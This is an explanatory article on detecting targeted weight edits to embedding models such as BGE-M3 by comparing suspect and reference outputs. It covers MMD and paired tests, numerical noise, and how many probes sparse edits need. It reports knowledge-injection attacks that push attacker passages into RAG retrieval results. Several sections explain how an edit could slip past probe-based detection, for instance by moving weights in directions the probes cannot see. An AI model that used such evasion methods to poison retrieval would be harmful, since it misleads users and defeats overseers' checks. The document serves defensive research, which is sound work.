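# Detecting targeted edits to embedding models by comparing their behavior

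## Embedding models, targeted edits and tests that compare two models

An embedding model is a machine-learning model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that are close together. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, the distance between two vectors suggests how closely related their texts are. Search engines use embedding models to find documents that share a query's meaning but not its words. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems use them to retrieve passages from a collection, which a language model then uses to write its answer.

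An embedding model's vectors determine which documents a search returns, so anyone who can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can change search results without altering any documents. A targeted edit is a change to the weights meant to alter only what a few chosen queries retrieve. A defender who suspects such an edit can send the same texts to the suspect model and a trusted reference model and compare the vectors. How much the comparison reveals depends on how far the edit's effects spread beyond the target queries and how much legitimate retraining moves the same vectors.

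### How an embedding model ranks documents

Most systems score a document by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the document's vector d:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Many models scale every vector to length 1, so the score equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. One such model is BGE-M3, an open multilingual model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In the search system of *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), BGE-M3 gives each text a unit-length vector of 1,024 entries, and the program sorts the documents by dot product.

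Two entries are enough to show how a result can flip. Take three documents with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), and one query before and after an edit:

| Query vector | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.28 | A |
| After: (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | B |

The documents stayed where they were. The query's vector moved a distance of 0.358, crossed the line halfway between A and B, and B took first place. Any other query whose vector stayed put still gets its old results. (Moving B towards the query would have had the same effect on this query, but it could also have changed B's rank for others.)

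To reverse the ranking of two documents, the query's vector has to move at least half the gap between their scores. If it moves a distance m, the gap changes by at most m times the distance between the documents' vectors, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. In BAAI's model card, *bge m3*, the query "What is BGE M3?" scores 0.6265 against a passage about the model and 0.3477 against a passage about BM25, an older method that matches words. The gap is 0.279, so the query's vector has to move by at least 0.139 for the BM25 passage to score higher.

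Targeted edits work on real embedding models. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited two open models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and counted how many of the attacker's passages reached the top five results for 100 target queries. The average rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions and from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO, both standard sets of search questions. The rise on HotpotQA, from 4.72 to 5.00, is less informative because the attacker's passages nearly filled the top five before the edit. Liu and colleagues report that retrieval for other queries stayed largely the same.

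### What the defender receives

The defender's reference model is a version they have reason to trust. For BGE-M3, the natural choice is BAAI's official *bge-m3* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where a commit identifier specifies an exact version of the files. The defender may get the suspect model as a download that is supposed to be the same model, as a community fine-tune (a version that someone has trained further), or through an API, a remote service that takes in text and returns vectors. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, changes it and republishes it, which corresponds to the first two routes.

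Community versions of embedding models are common. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 355 fine-tunes of BGE-M3 and 67 quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. A Korean fine-tune had more than 85,000 downloads and one quantized copy had more than 12,000. The number of fine-tunes keeps growing, and another Hugging Face page lists 544. Developers pick these versions because they handle a language or specialist field better or fit on smaller machines.

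All of the fine-tunes have weights that differ from BAAI's, which is why people download them, so a difference in weights is no evidence of harm. The defender has to determine whether the model has changed and, if it has, whether the change is a targeted edit or benign fine-tuning, meaning further training for a legitimate purpose. A fine-tune can also contain both, which makes the kind of change even harder to determine.

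### File hashes and signatures

A defender can check whether downloaded weights are an exact copy of the reference by comparing file hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same and need no further comparison. The defender should also hash the accompanying files, because a different tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) changes the vectors even when the weights are intact.

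A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because the hash can change even when the weights have the same values. Lucie666's *bge-m3-burnpack* is a conversion of BGE-M3 to a file format for Rust programs, made without any training. Two conversions from the same source with the same settings produced files of identical size but different bytes, although the weights had the same values. On three test sentences, every entry of the converted model's vectors was within 0.00000035 of a standard implementation's. The hash also changes after both honest fine-tuning and a malicious edit, and it can't be used to tell the two apart.

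A signature links a model's hashes to its publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation under which a publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. A user can then check that the model comes from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. NVIDIA already signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. But a signature doesn't rule out changes made before signing. Google (2025) says the guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy and not compromised, and a publisher who edits a model and then signs it still produces a valid signature. The safetensors file format guards against hidden executable code in weight files but, as Dai and colleagues point out, not against altered weights.

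A user of an embedding model API has no model file to hash, so they can only check for changes by comparing vectors. In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noticed quite different results on short English phrases between March 26 and March 29, 2026, and asked whether the company had changed the model and whether a version could be pinned. Someone replied that the embedding models had not changed in quite some time and that the user might check their own code, but gave no evidence.

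### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

A statistical test that compares two models starts with a null hypothesis, the default claim that the test is meant to refute. The simplest one here is that the suspect model gives the same outputs as the reference model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and the defender sets it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. A test that always raises an alarm has 100% power but is useless, so power means little without the false-alarm rate.

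A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one to check whether companies that sell access to a language model serve the model they name. They compared completions from the service with completions from the reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against distortions such as quantization.

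Rejecting the null hypothesis that "the outputs are the same" shows that something changed, but not what kind of change it was. To learn that, the defender needs a wider null hypothesis that includes every innocent explanation. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for text services. Its null hypothesis covers the legitimate ways of running the named model, which differ among honest providers. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9% on all 26 honest services in the main test. When another model wrote 10% of the responses, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Such a null hypothesis is harder to define for embedding models. A tester can list the usual ways to run a model, but nobody has a list of all benign fine-tuning, which includes any legitimate training on any data.

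### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

The test that Gao and colleagues use rests on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, which they take from Gretton and colleagues (2012). It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two outputs are. For distributions P and Q,

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and 𝔼 stands for the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the groups come from the same distribution, these cancel. (Many authors call this quantity the squared MMD.)

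Suppose the defender sends three probes, inputs chosen for the comparison, to both models. The reference model returns (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). The suspect model returns (1, 0), (0.80, 0.60) and (0, 1). Only the middle probe has moved, and it is the query from the retrieval example. With cosine similarity as the kernel, and counting each point's similarity of 1 with itself:

- within the reference outputs, the nine similarities add up to 5.48, an average of 0.6089;
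- within the suspect outputs, they add up to 5.80, an average of 0.6444;
- between the two groups, they add up to 5.576, an average of 0.6196.

The MMD is 0.6089 + 0.6444 − 2 × 0.6196, or about 0.014. (Gao and colleagues divide the within-group sums by N(N−1), the number of pairs of different points, so that their estimate does not lean upwards in small samples. Including the self-pairs keeps the arithmetic short.)

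The defender can use a permutation test to judge whether an MMD of 0.014 is large, without assuming how the outputs are distributed. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "suspect" are arbitrary, so the defender pools all six vectors, splits them into two new groups of three, and computes the MMD again. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original, and the test raises an alarm when that share falls below the chosen false-alarm rate. There are ten ways to split six vectors into two groups of three. Four of them give exactly 0.014 and the other six give more, so the p-value is 1. That is the weakest possible evidence of a change, even though the edit has replaced the query's top result.

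Six points are too few for any permutation test to reach a 5% threshold. But the test also ignores which output belongs to which probe, and adding more probes would not fix that underlying problem. A paired comparison keeps this information by measuring the distance between the two models' outputs on each probe. Here the distances are 0, 0.358 and 0, and the nonzero distance identifies the altered query.

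Pooling can hide even a large change. Suppose the suspect model swapped its vectors for the first and third probes, so that each query retrieved the other's documents. The two pooled sets would contain exactly the same vectors, so the MMD would be zero with any kernel. A better kernel is therefore only a partial remedy. With cosine similarity on unit vectors, the MMD is the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors, so it misses any change that leaves the average the same. A universal kernel gives zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can detect any of these changes that alter the pooled distribution, which the swap does not.

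An MMD test can compare two models prompt by prompt instead of pooling their outputs. The kernel that Gao and colleagues chose does this by counting two outputs as similar only if they answer the same prompt. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the test has a distribution of answers to compare for each prompt. An embedding model gives only one vector per text. With a cosine kernel on unit vectors, the formula for a single probe therefore reduces to 2 − 2cos(x, y), the squared distance between the two models' vectors x and y, and the MMD becomes an average of paired comparisons.

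Averaging can hide a change in a single probe. With 1,000 probes of which only this one moved, the pooled MMD falls to about 0.0000001 and the average squared distance to 0.00013, while the largest single distance is still 0.358. A defender looking for a narrow edit would therefore rather keep the largest distance than the average, though this helps only if at least one probe moves.

### How much the vectors vary when nothing has changed

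A paired comparison needs a threshold for how far apart two vectors may be before the defender concludes that the model has changed. Unlike a language model, which picks its words partly at random, an unchanged embedding model gives different vectors for the same text only because of numerical error. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums.

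The error can be exactly zero on one machine with one setup. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations, and the repeats within each configuration gave identical vectors. Switching from the standard 32-bit number format (FP32) moved the vectors by 0.00057 for the 16-bit format FP16 and by 0.0063 for BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Even the larger figure is less than a twentieth of the 0.139 change required to alter the top result in BAAI's example.

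Hardware can also change a model's embeddings slightly. In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) ran one small embedding model on a Windows PC and on a MacBook with a different type of processor. All five vector entries that Gudur inspected differed at the bit level, but the cosine similarity between the two machines' vectors stayed above 0.9999. Differences of that size can still reorder documents with nearly tied scores, so a defender who compares ranked lists instead of vectors will see some swaps even when nobody has edited the model.

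None of these studies measured how batch size, the number of texts the computer processes together, affects finished embeddings, but two works on related kinds of model give an idea of the effect. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size alone shifted the internal activations of language models by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% in BF16, by less than 0.2% in FP16, and by almost nothing in FP32. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) found that repeating an identical setup reproduced text classifiers' scores bit for bit. Changing only the batch shape changed no labels in FP32, but in BF16 it shifted predicted probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points. A defender who has both sets of weights can easily control for this by running the two models on the same machine, in FP32, with the same batches. The distance between two copies of the same model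 should then be zero or very close to it.

A live service offers no such control. The best available figures come from *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about text-embedding-3-small. One participant embedded a question and a paragraph 100 times and computed their similarity each time. Most calls gave 0.824534, and the results ranged from 0.824468 to 0.824574. This variation of about 0.0001 is far too small to be mistaken for an edit that changes a clear winner.

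The user who started the thread had embedded one short title, "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege", in pairs of consecutive calls. The two vectors were usually identical or had a cosine similarity of 0.9999994, but about a quarter of the time the similarity was 0.968. The gap remained after the user rescaled the vectors, and the distance the user reported between them, 0.252, is what a cosine of 0.968 implies for vectors of length 1. Another participant's explanation, that the user's code took a dot product without scaling the vectors first, therefore does not hold up. Nobody in the thread found the cause.

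This is one text on one service, and such cases may well be rare. But 0.252 is nearly twice the minimum move in BAAI's example, so a defender who had made one call before and one after would have had good reason to suspect an edit. Repeating each probe several times guards against this false alarm, because the defender can see a text's embedding flip between two vectors within the same hour, with no change of model. The repeats do use up calls that could have gone to new probes, though.

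## The view that any change shows up in ordinary probes

The most optimistic view is that a defender can detect any edit with a few arbitrary probes, without guessing which queries the attacker chose. The argument is that all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so training that changes some outputs will also change others, even for texts unrelated to the training. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models that generate text, and it is strong for ordinary changes to those models.

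### Traces on unrelated text

The most direct evidence of leakage is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examines 33 language models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as loving cats, giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking cakes. The experimenters ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the activations (the numbers passed between layers) on the first five tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) and averaged the difference between the two models.

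The difference was related to the fine-tuning even though the text was not. Translated into words, the difference gave "stocks" and "investments" for the financial model and "culinary" for the baking one. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

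Gao and colleagues found leakage in generated text, without looking at activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, then compared each model with the original on Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 small updates), their test detected the change more than half the time, even in the model trained only on code. They took this to suggest that full fine-tuning is hard to confine to one kind of text, and added that this could matter for model editing.

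If the remark holds for targeted edits, an attacker can't change the model's behavior on a few queries and leave everything else exactly as it was. But Gao and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, not targeted edits. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and does nothing to preserve the model's other behavior.

There is also evidence that the trace left by finetuning depends on how the training is done. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the trace to overfitting, because every training sample shared a theme and the model became biased toward that theme on all text. Removing the average difference from the activations made the model worse on its training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well. Developers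 often mix in general text anyway, to keep a model from losing what it learned earlier, so a faint trace does not rule out extensive training.

### How few probes are enough

Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, uses 25 prompts. Each is a 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model continues for up to 50 tokens. Ten samples per prompt give 250 continuations from each model. The MMD's kernel, based on the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. The test reports a difference when continuations from the same model agree at clearly more positions than continuations from different models.

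The median power of 77.4% comes from trials with quantized models and with watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. Power varied widely across these trials. Against 8-bit quantization, it was 100% for Llama-3 70B but only 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. For Gemma-2 9B, the test detected even 4-bit quantization only 12% of the time.

The kernel also misses changes that affect only how words are combined, because it compares outputs one position at a time. Suppose one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another splits evenly between "red bus" and "blue car". Every word is equally common at its position in both models, so the MMD is zero however many samples the tester collects. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the kernel works well on the changes they expect and needs far fewer samples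 than kernels that can detect such differences.

In the summer of 2024, they then ran the test on 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. They accepted both full-precision and FP16 weights, and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both. They flagged eleven of the 31. The output of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as Llama-3 8B's output differs from that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

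Generated text omits most of what a model has computed. Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to shrink the probe to the single letter "x". They ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities, which fluctuate slightly from call to call. After ten calls to each version of the model, they average each token's log probability, take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and assess it with a permutation test.

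They built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change this method can detect. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The least fine-tuned variants were trained for one step on one conversation. Five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights gave 290 variants. The score is the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

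| Method | Probes | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens of output | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the choice hardly mattered. The longest prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x". Their explanation, which is also the central claim of the optimistic view, is that fine-tuning and quantization typically affect all of a model's weights, so almost any input will reveal the change.

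The results were much weaker for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. All three methods performed poorly on it. Chauvin and colleagues think this is because LoRA changes are smaller. One step of LoRA moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as a single full step. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the size of a change, not how widely it spreads. The benchmark has no variants in which someone made a large change and tried to keep it narrow.

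Chauvin and colleagues mention one kind of change that their probe could miss. A provider could shorten a model's answers by making it more likely to stop, which might not change the first token. They think providers rarely make such changes.

### Probes on the border between two answers

Most services don't return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recover much of the lost sensitivity from text alone by using Border Inputs, prompts for which the model's two best candidates for the next token are tied, or close enough that the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the service always returns the same token.

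The theory behind this is a formula for the signal-to-noise ratio of a change. A language model gives each token a score, divides the scores by a number τ called the temperature, and converts them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring token. If the weights move a small distance in a direction h, the ratio for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h$$

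Here J_z is the matrix of rates at which each token's score changes with each weight. Multiplying it by h gives a vector v of how fast each score rises as the weights move along h. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of one token drawn with the model's probabilities p. The expression equals the variance of v across tokens drawn from p, divided by τ². A change is therefore easy to detect if it raises the scores of some likely tokens more than others. If it raises all scores equally, the probabilities stay the same and the change can't be detected.

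With only two candidate tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,(v_1-v_2)^2}{\tau^2}$$

If the change moves the two scores apart at a rate of 1, the result depends heavily on whether they were tied to begin with:

| Temperature | Scores tied | Scores 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

At a temperature of 1, the tie makes little difference. As the temperature falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit for the tied prompt and shrinks to zero for the other prompt. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition. They also prove that, for small changes and many samples, the power of the best possible test depends only on this ratio, the size of the change, the number of samples and the false-alarm rate.

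Exact ties should be infinitely rare, but rounding and numerical noise on busy servers make near-ties behave like ties. Finding near-ties doesn't require access to the weights. The method sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts whose answers differ. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

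On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, hourly checks of this kind reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The MMD test of Gao and colleagues, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much. For models fine-tuned for a single step, the AUC was still 0.87.

Border Inputs turned up on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

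These probes are less arbitrary than the letter "x", because the tester has to search for them on each model. A Border Input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a Border Input for another. But the tester can search without knowing what the change will be, so the method still fits the optimistic view.

### What carries over to embedding models

Embedding models are easier to compare than language models in one respect, because their outputs aren't randomly sampled. Most of the methods above average out or work around the random sampling in language models. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) showed how much easier the task becomes without that randomness. They gave a provider's model and a trusted copy the same random seed, so that both should choose the same token at every step, and over 98% of tokens matched. By scoring the remaining mismatches,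 they detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. They needed only two tokens when they compared the models' activations instead.

An embedding model needs no seed, and the vector it returns holds much more information than a word. A defender with both sets of weights could therefore detect an ordinary full fine-tune by comparing their outputs on one or two arbitrary sentences. None of these studies tested this on an embedding model, but the inference is fairly safe because such training changes practically every weight, and running both models in FP32 on one machine leaves almost no noise to hide the effect.

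The counterpart of Border Inputs in search is a query for which two documents are almost tied for first place. A slight movement of the query's vector would swap the two documents, so such queries could help a defender who sees only a ranked list of results. However, the small hardware differences that Gudur measured would also swap them. A defender who can see the vectors can measure the movement directly and doesn't need such queries.

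Remote services are harder to check because their vectors vary between calls. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a procedure for language models that might also work for them. For each prompt, it collects several responses, embeds them and measures the distance between the new set and a baseline set. A permutation test on the summed distances gives a p-value for each round, and the procedure combines the evidence from successive rounds. For an embedding service, the defender could use the returned vectors directly. If a text's vector flips between two values, the baseline would show both, provided it included enough repeats.

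The kind of change is the harder obstacle to applying these results to targeted edits. The studies above cover quantization, watermarks, deleted weights, random noise, replaced models and fine-tuning on chats, code or a narrow theme. No one in these studies tried to change a few outputs while preserving the rest, which is the purpose of a targeted edit. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of output-based tests against adversaries, which concluded that software-only methods are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

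The Border Input theorem has the same limitation. Under the theorem, the signal at a tied prompt grows without limit for almost every direction of change. The exceptions are the directions that raise the tied tokens' scores equally, so that v₁ = v₂. Chauvin and colleagues prove that these exceptions have measure zero, so a direction chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them. However, someone making a targeted edit could choose one deliberately.

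In a large model this exceptional set is enormous. For a two-way tie, the set is defined by one linear equation, v₁ = v₂, which leaves 999,999,999 independent directions in a model with a billion weights. Five Border Inputs with two-way ties rule out at most five dimensions.

A similar count applies to embedding models. BGE-M3 returns 1,024 numbers for each probe, so a small change to the weights has to satisfy at most 1,024 linear equations to keep them all fixed. A thousand probes impose at most about a million equations, which still leaves more than 99% of the dimensions of weight space free in a model with 500 million weights.

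This count shows that invisible directions exist, but it doesn't show that real edits follow them. Real edits might not do so exactly. The equations describe small changes, and a larger change in the same direction can still alter the probes' outputs. The defender can also keep the probes secret, so that nobody can preserve their outputs deliberately. But an edit that leaves the outputs for ordinary queries unchanged will tend to leave the probes' outputs unchanged too, to the extent that the probes resemble ordinary queries.

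Whether ordinary probes reveal a real edit depends on how completely the edit preserves everything else. Liu and colleagues reported that retrieval for other queries stayed largely the same, which seems to count against the optimistic view, but search results can stay the same even when the vectors change. In BAAI's example, a query's vector has to move by at least 0.139 before the top result changes, while an FP32 comparison on one machine could detect a movement thousands of times smaller. An edit could therefore leave every other search result intact and still be obvious to a defender who has both models. Only measuring the vectors of edited models can show whether real edits are detectable this way.

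### A harmless change raises the same alarm

Even if every edit shows up in ordinary probes, the defender learns only that the model has changed. The tests' sensitivity is a disadvantage here, because a method that can detect one step of training on one conversation will also detect practically any legitimate fine-tune.

Hugging Face lists 544 fine-tunes of BGE-M3. If exactly one of them contained a targeted edit, a test that detected every change would flag all 544. The chance that any particular model was the edited one would be 1 in 544 both before and after the test. An alarm is evidence of a targeted edit only if it is more likely for an edited model than for an ordinary fine-tune, and here it is certain for both.

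Chauvin and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of these, Nebius AI, also said it makes changes regularly. The test couldn't explain the changes either, because it doesn't distinguish a new model from new server software. Chauvin and colleagues don't consider this a serious flaw. They think providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because it can make research irreproducible, and that an inexpensive test can prompt a closer investigation.

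Relying on ordinary probes is reasonable when a model is supposed to stay the same. If an embedding provider promises a fixed version, any real change breaks that promise, whatever its purpose. The same applies to a file described as a plain format conversion of BGE-M3. In these cases, the aim is to find out whether anything has changed, and a few ordinary probes may well be enough. Detecting a change in a community fine-tune adds no information, because the model is already known to differ from the original.

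One way to reduce alarms from harmless changes is to measure something those changes mostly don't affect. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) does this for language models that use software tools. It offers a model several interchangeable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which one the model picks. It builds a profile of the model's preferences from 20 such tasks, with 50 samples each, and compares it with the reference model's profile using an MMD permutation test. The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself.

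The tool-choice test did better than older tests when the provider added its own instructions to the user's prompt, which changes the text but not the weights. It wrongly reported a different model in 7% of such cases, compared with 67% for the MMD test of Gao and colleagues and 53% for a test based on the ranks of the chosen words.

But this robustness doesn't extend to retraining. The 36 models included public fine-tunes from the Hermes family and the Llama and Mistral models they were based on, and the test flagged those pairs like all the others. Wang and colleagues found that each Hermes model was closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models, so the size of the difference can help indicate a model's ancestry, but not whether its developer's intentions were honest.

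The other way is to widen the null hypothesis, which can greatly reduce power. When Karvonen and colleagues counted two types of graphics processor as honest, the extra variation between them made a small change in temperature harder to detect in one of their models. The loss was much more severe in *API-TAIL*, where the tests had to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running each model. With thresholds set to allow for all of them, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had zero power against a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

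On the same task, the method in API-TAIL still had 33% power for one model and 89% for the other. It adjusts for the shift that legitimate settings cause across all the responses, then counts the remaining outliers. This works because a substitute model produces individual responses that stay unusual after the adjustment.

An equivalent for embedding models would discount the movement that fine-tuning causes across all probes, or set a tolerance for it, and then look for the few probes that moved differently. This requires knowing how benign fine-tuning moves individual vectors and having at least one probe close enough to the target queries to stand out, and arbitrary probes guarantee neither.

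## The view that a narrow edit escapes a general test

The opposite view is that random probes can easily miss a narrow edit. If an edit changes the vectors of one text in 10,000, a defender who sends 1,000 random probes will probably not send any of the affected texts, and both models will return the same vectors. Sending more probes helps, but a test that pools the outputs can need thousands of times as many as one that compares the models probe by probe.

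Edit sparsity, δ, is the share of the probe distribution whose embeddings the edit changes materially, so a smaller δ means a sparser edit. Suppose a defender draws probes evenly from a log of one million different queries. If an edit affects 100 of those queries, the number of target queries in Liu and colleagues' experiment, δ is 0.0001. If it affects only one, δ is 0.000001.

### Why a pooled test needs so many probes

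Statisticians describe a rare change with a contamination model. Let P be the distribution of the reference model's vectors and G the distribution of the altered vectors. The suspect model's vectors then follow the distribution

$$Q=(1-\delta)P+\delta G$$

so a random probe gives an altered vector with probability δ and an ordinary one otherwise. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, use this model to work out how rare a change an MMD test can detect.

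The kernel implicitly maps each output to a point in another space, and the MMD formula gives the squared distance between the two distributions' average points, hence the name squared MMD. If μ stands for these averages, then μ_Q = (1−δ)μ_P + δμ_G, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2=\delta^2\,\|\mu_P-\mu_G\|^2=\delta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,G)$$

At a δ of 0.0001, the squared MMD is 100 million times smaller than it would be if every output came from G. (A real edit replaces the vectors of particular texts, not a random share of P. The squared MMD is then δ² times the squared MMD between those texts' old and new vectors, so sparsity has the same effect.)

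The defender has to find this small signal among random fluctuations. Even if the models are identical, two random samples of their outputs differ slightly, so the estimated squared MMD is not exactly zero. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya prove that the estimate, multiplied by the total number of vectors, converges to a fixed distribution as the samples grow, so the fluctuation is of order 1/n for n probes per model. The signal stands out once δ² times a constant exceeds another constant divided by n, so n has to grow as 1/δ². If an edit is ten times sparser, the test needs a hundred times as many probes.

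The constant depends on the kernel and on how far the vectors move. The defender needs between 2/δ² and 3/δ² probes per model for a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power if the kernel is cosine, the vectors are spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, and the edit moves every affected vector by 0.358 in the same direction. Real embeddings cluster in fewer directions, so the number is usually higher. Sending the same probes to both models doesn't fix the pooled test, because the permutation test shuffles labels across the whole pool and its threshold is still of order 1/n.

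Computation is a further obstacle. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) note in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* that the standard MMD test takes time proportional to the square of the number of vectors, because it compares every pair. With 100 million probes per model, computing the test statistic once takes about 20,000 trillion comparisons, before any permutations. A cosine kernel avoids this, since the defender can average the vectors first. Faster versions that skip most of the pairs have much lower power. The method in *Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025) shuffles groups of observations instead of single ones, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the permutations. It detects differences at the same rate as the standard test, so it does not reduce the number of probes needed.

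No pooled test can improve on this slow rate in every case. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) proves that the MMD test is optimal, up to a constant factor, for distributions a given MMD apart. The smallest MMD (not squared) that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√n, as *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also notes. Under the contamination model, the MMD is proportional to δ, so n must again grow as 1/δ².

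Optimality in this sense concerns the hardest pair of distributions at a given distance, and some edits are easier to detect. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) uses a criterion based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The best possible test succeeds if the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is much larger than 1/n and fails if it is much smaller. When the altered vectors fall among the ordinary ones, the squared distance is proportional to δ², so the defender needs about 1/δ² probes. The squared distance rises to about δ if the altered vectors fall where no ordinary text's vector lies. The defender then needs only about 1/δ probes, because one such vector is enough to detect the edit.

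An attacker has little reason to put vectors in such a place. A target query's new vector has to lie near the document the attacker wants it to retrieve, and ordinary queries about that document's subject lie there too.

### Comparing the models probe by probe

A paired comparison makes every edit the easy case. If the suspect model has had no benign fine-tuning and both models run on one machine in FP32, only the affected probes have a positive distance, and one positive distance is enough to establish that the model has changed. An altered vector can look ordinary and still be detected, because it differs from the reference model's vector for the same text.

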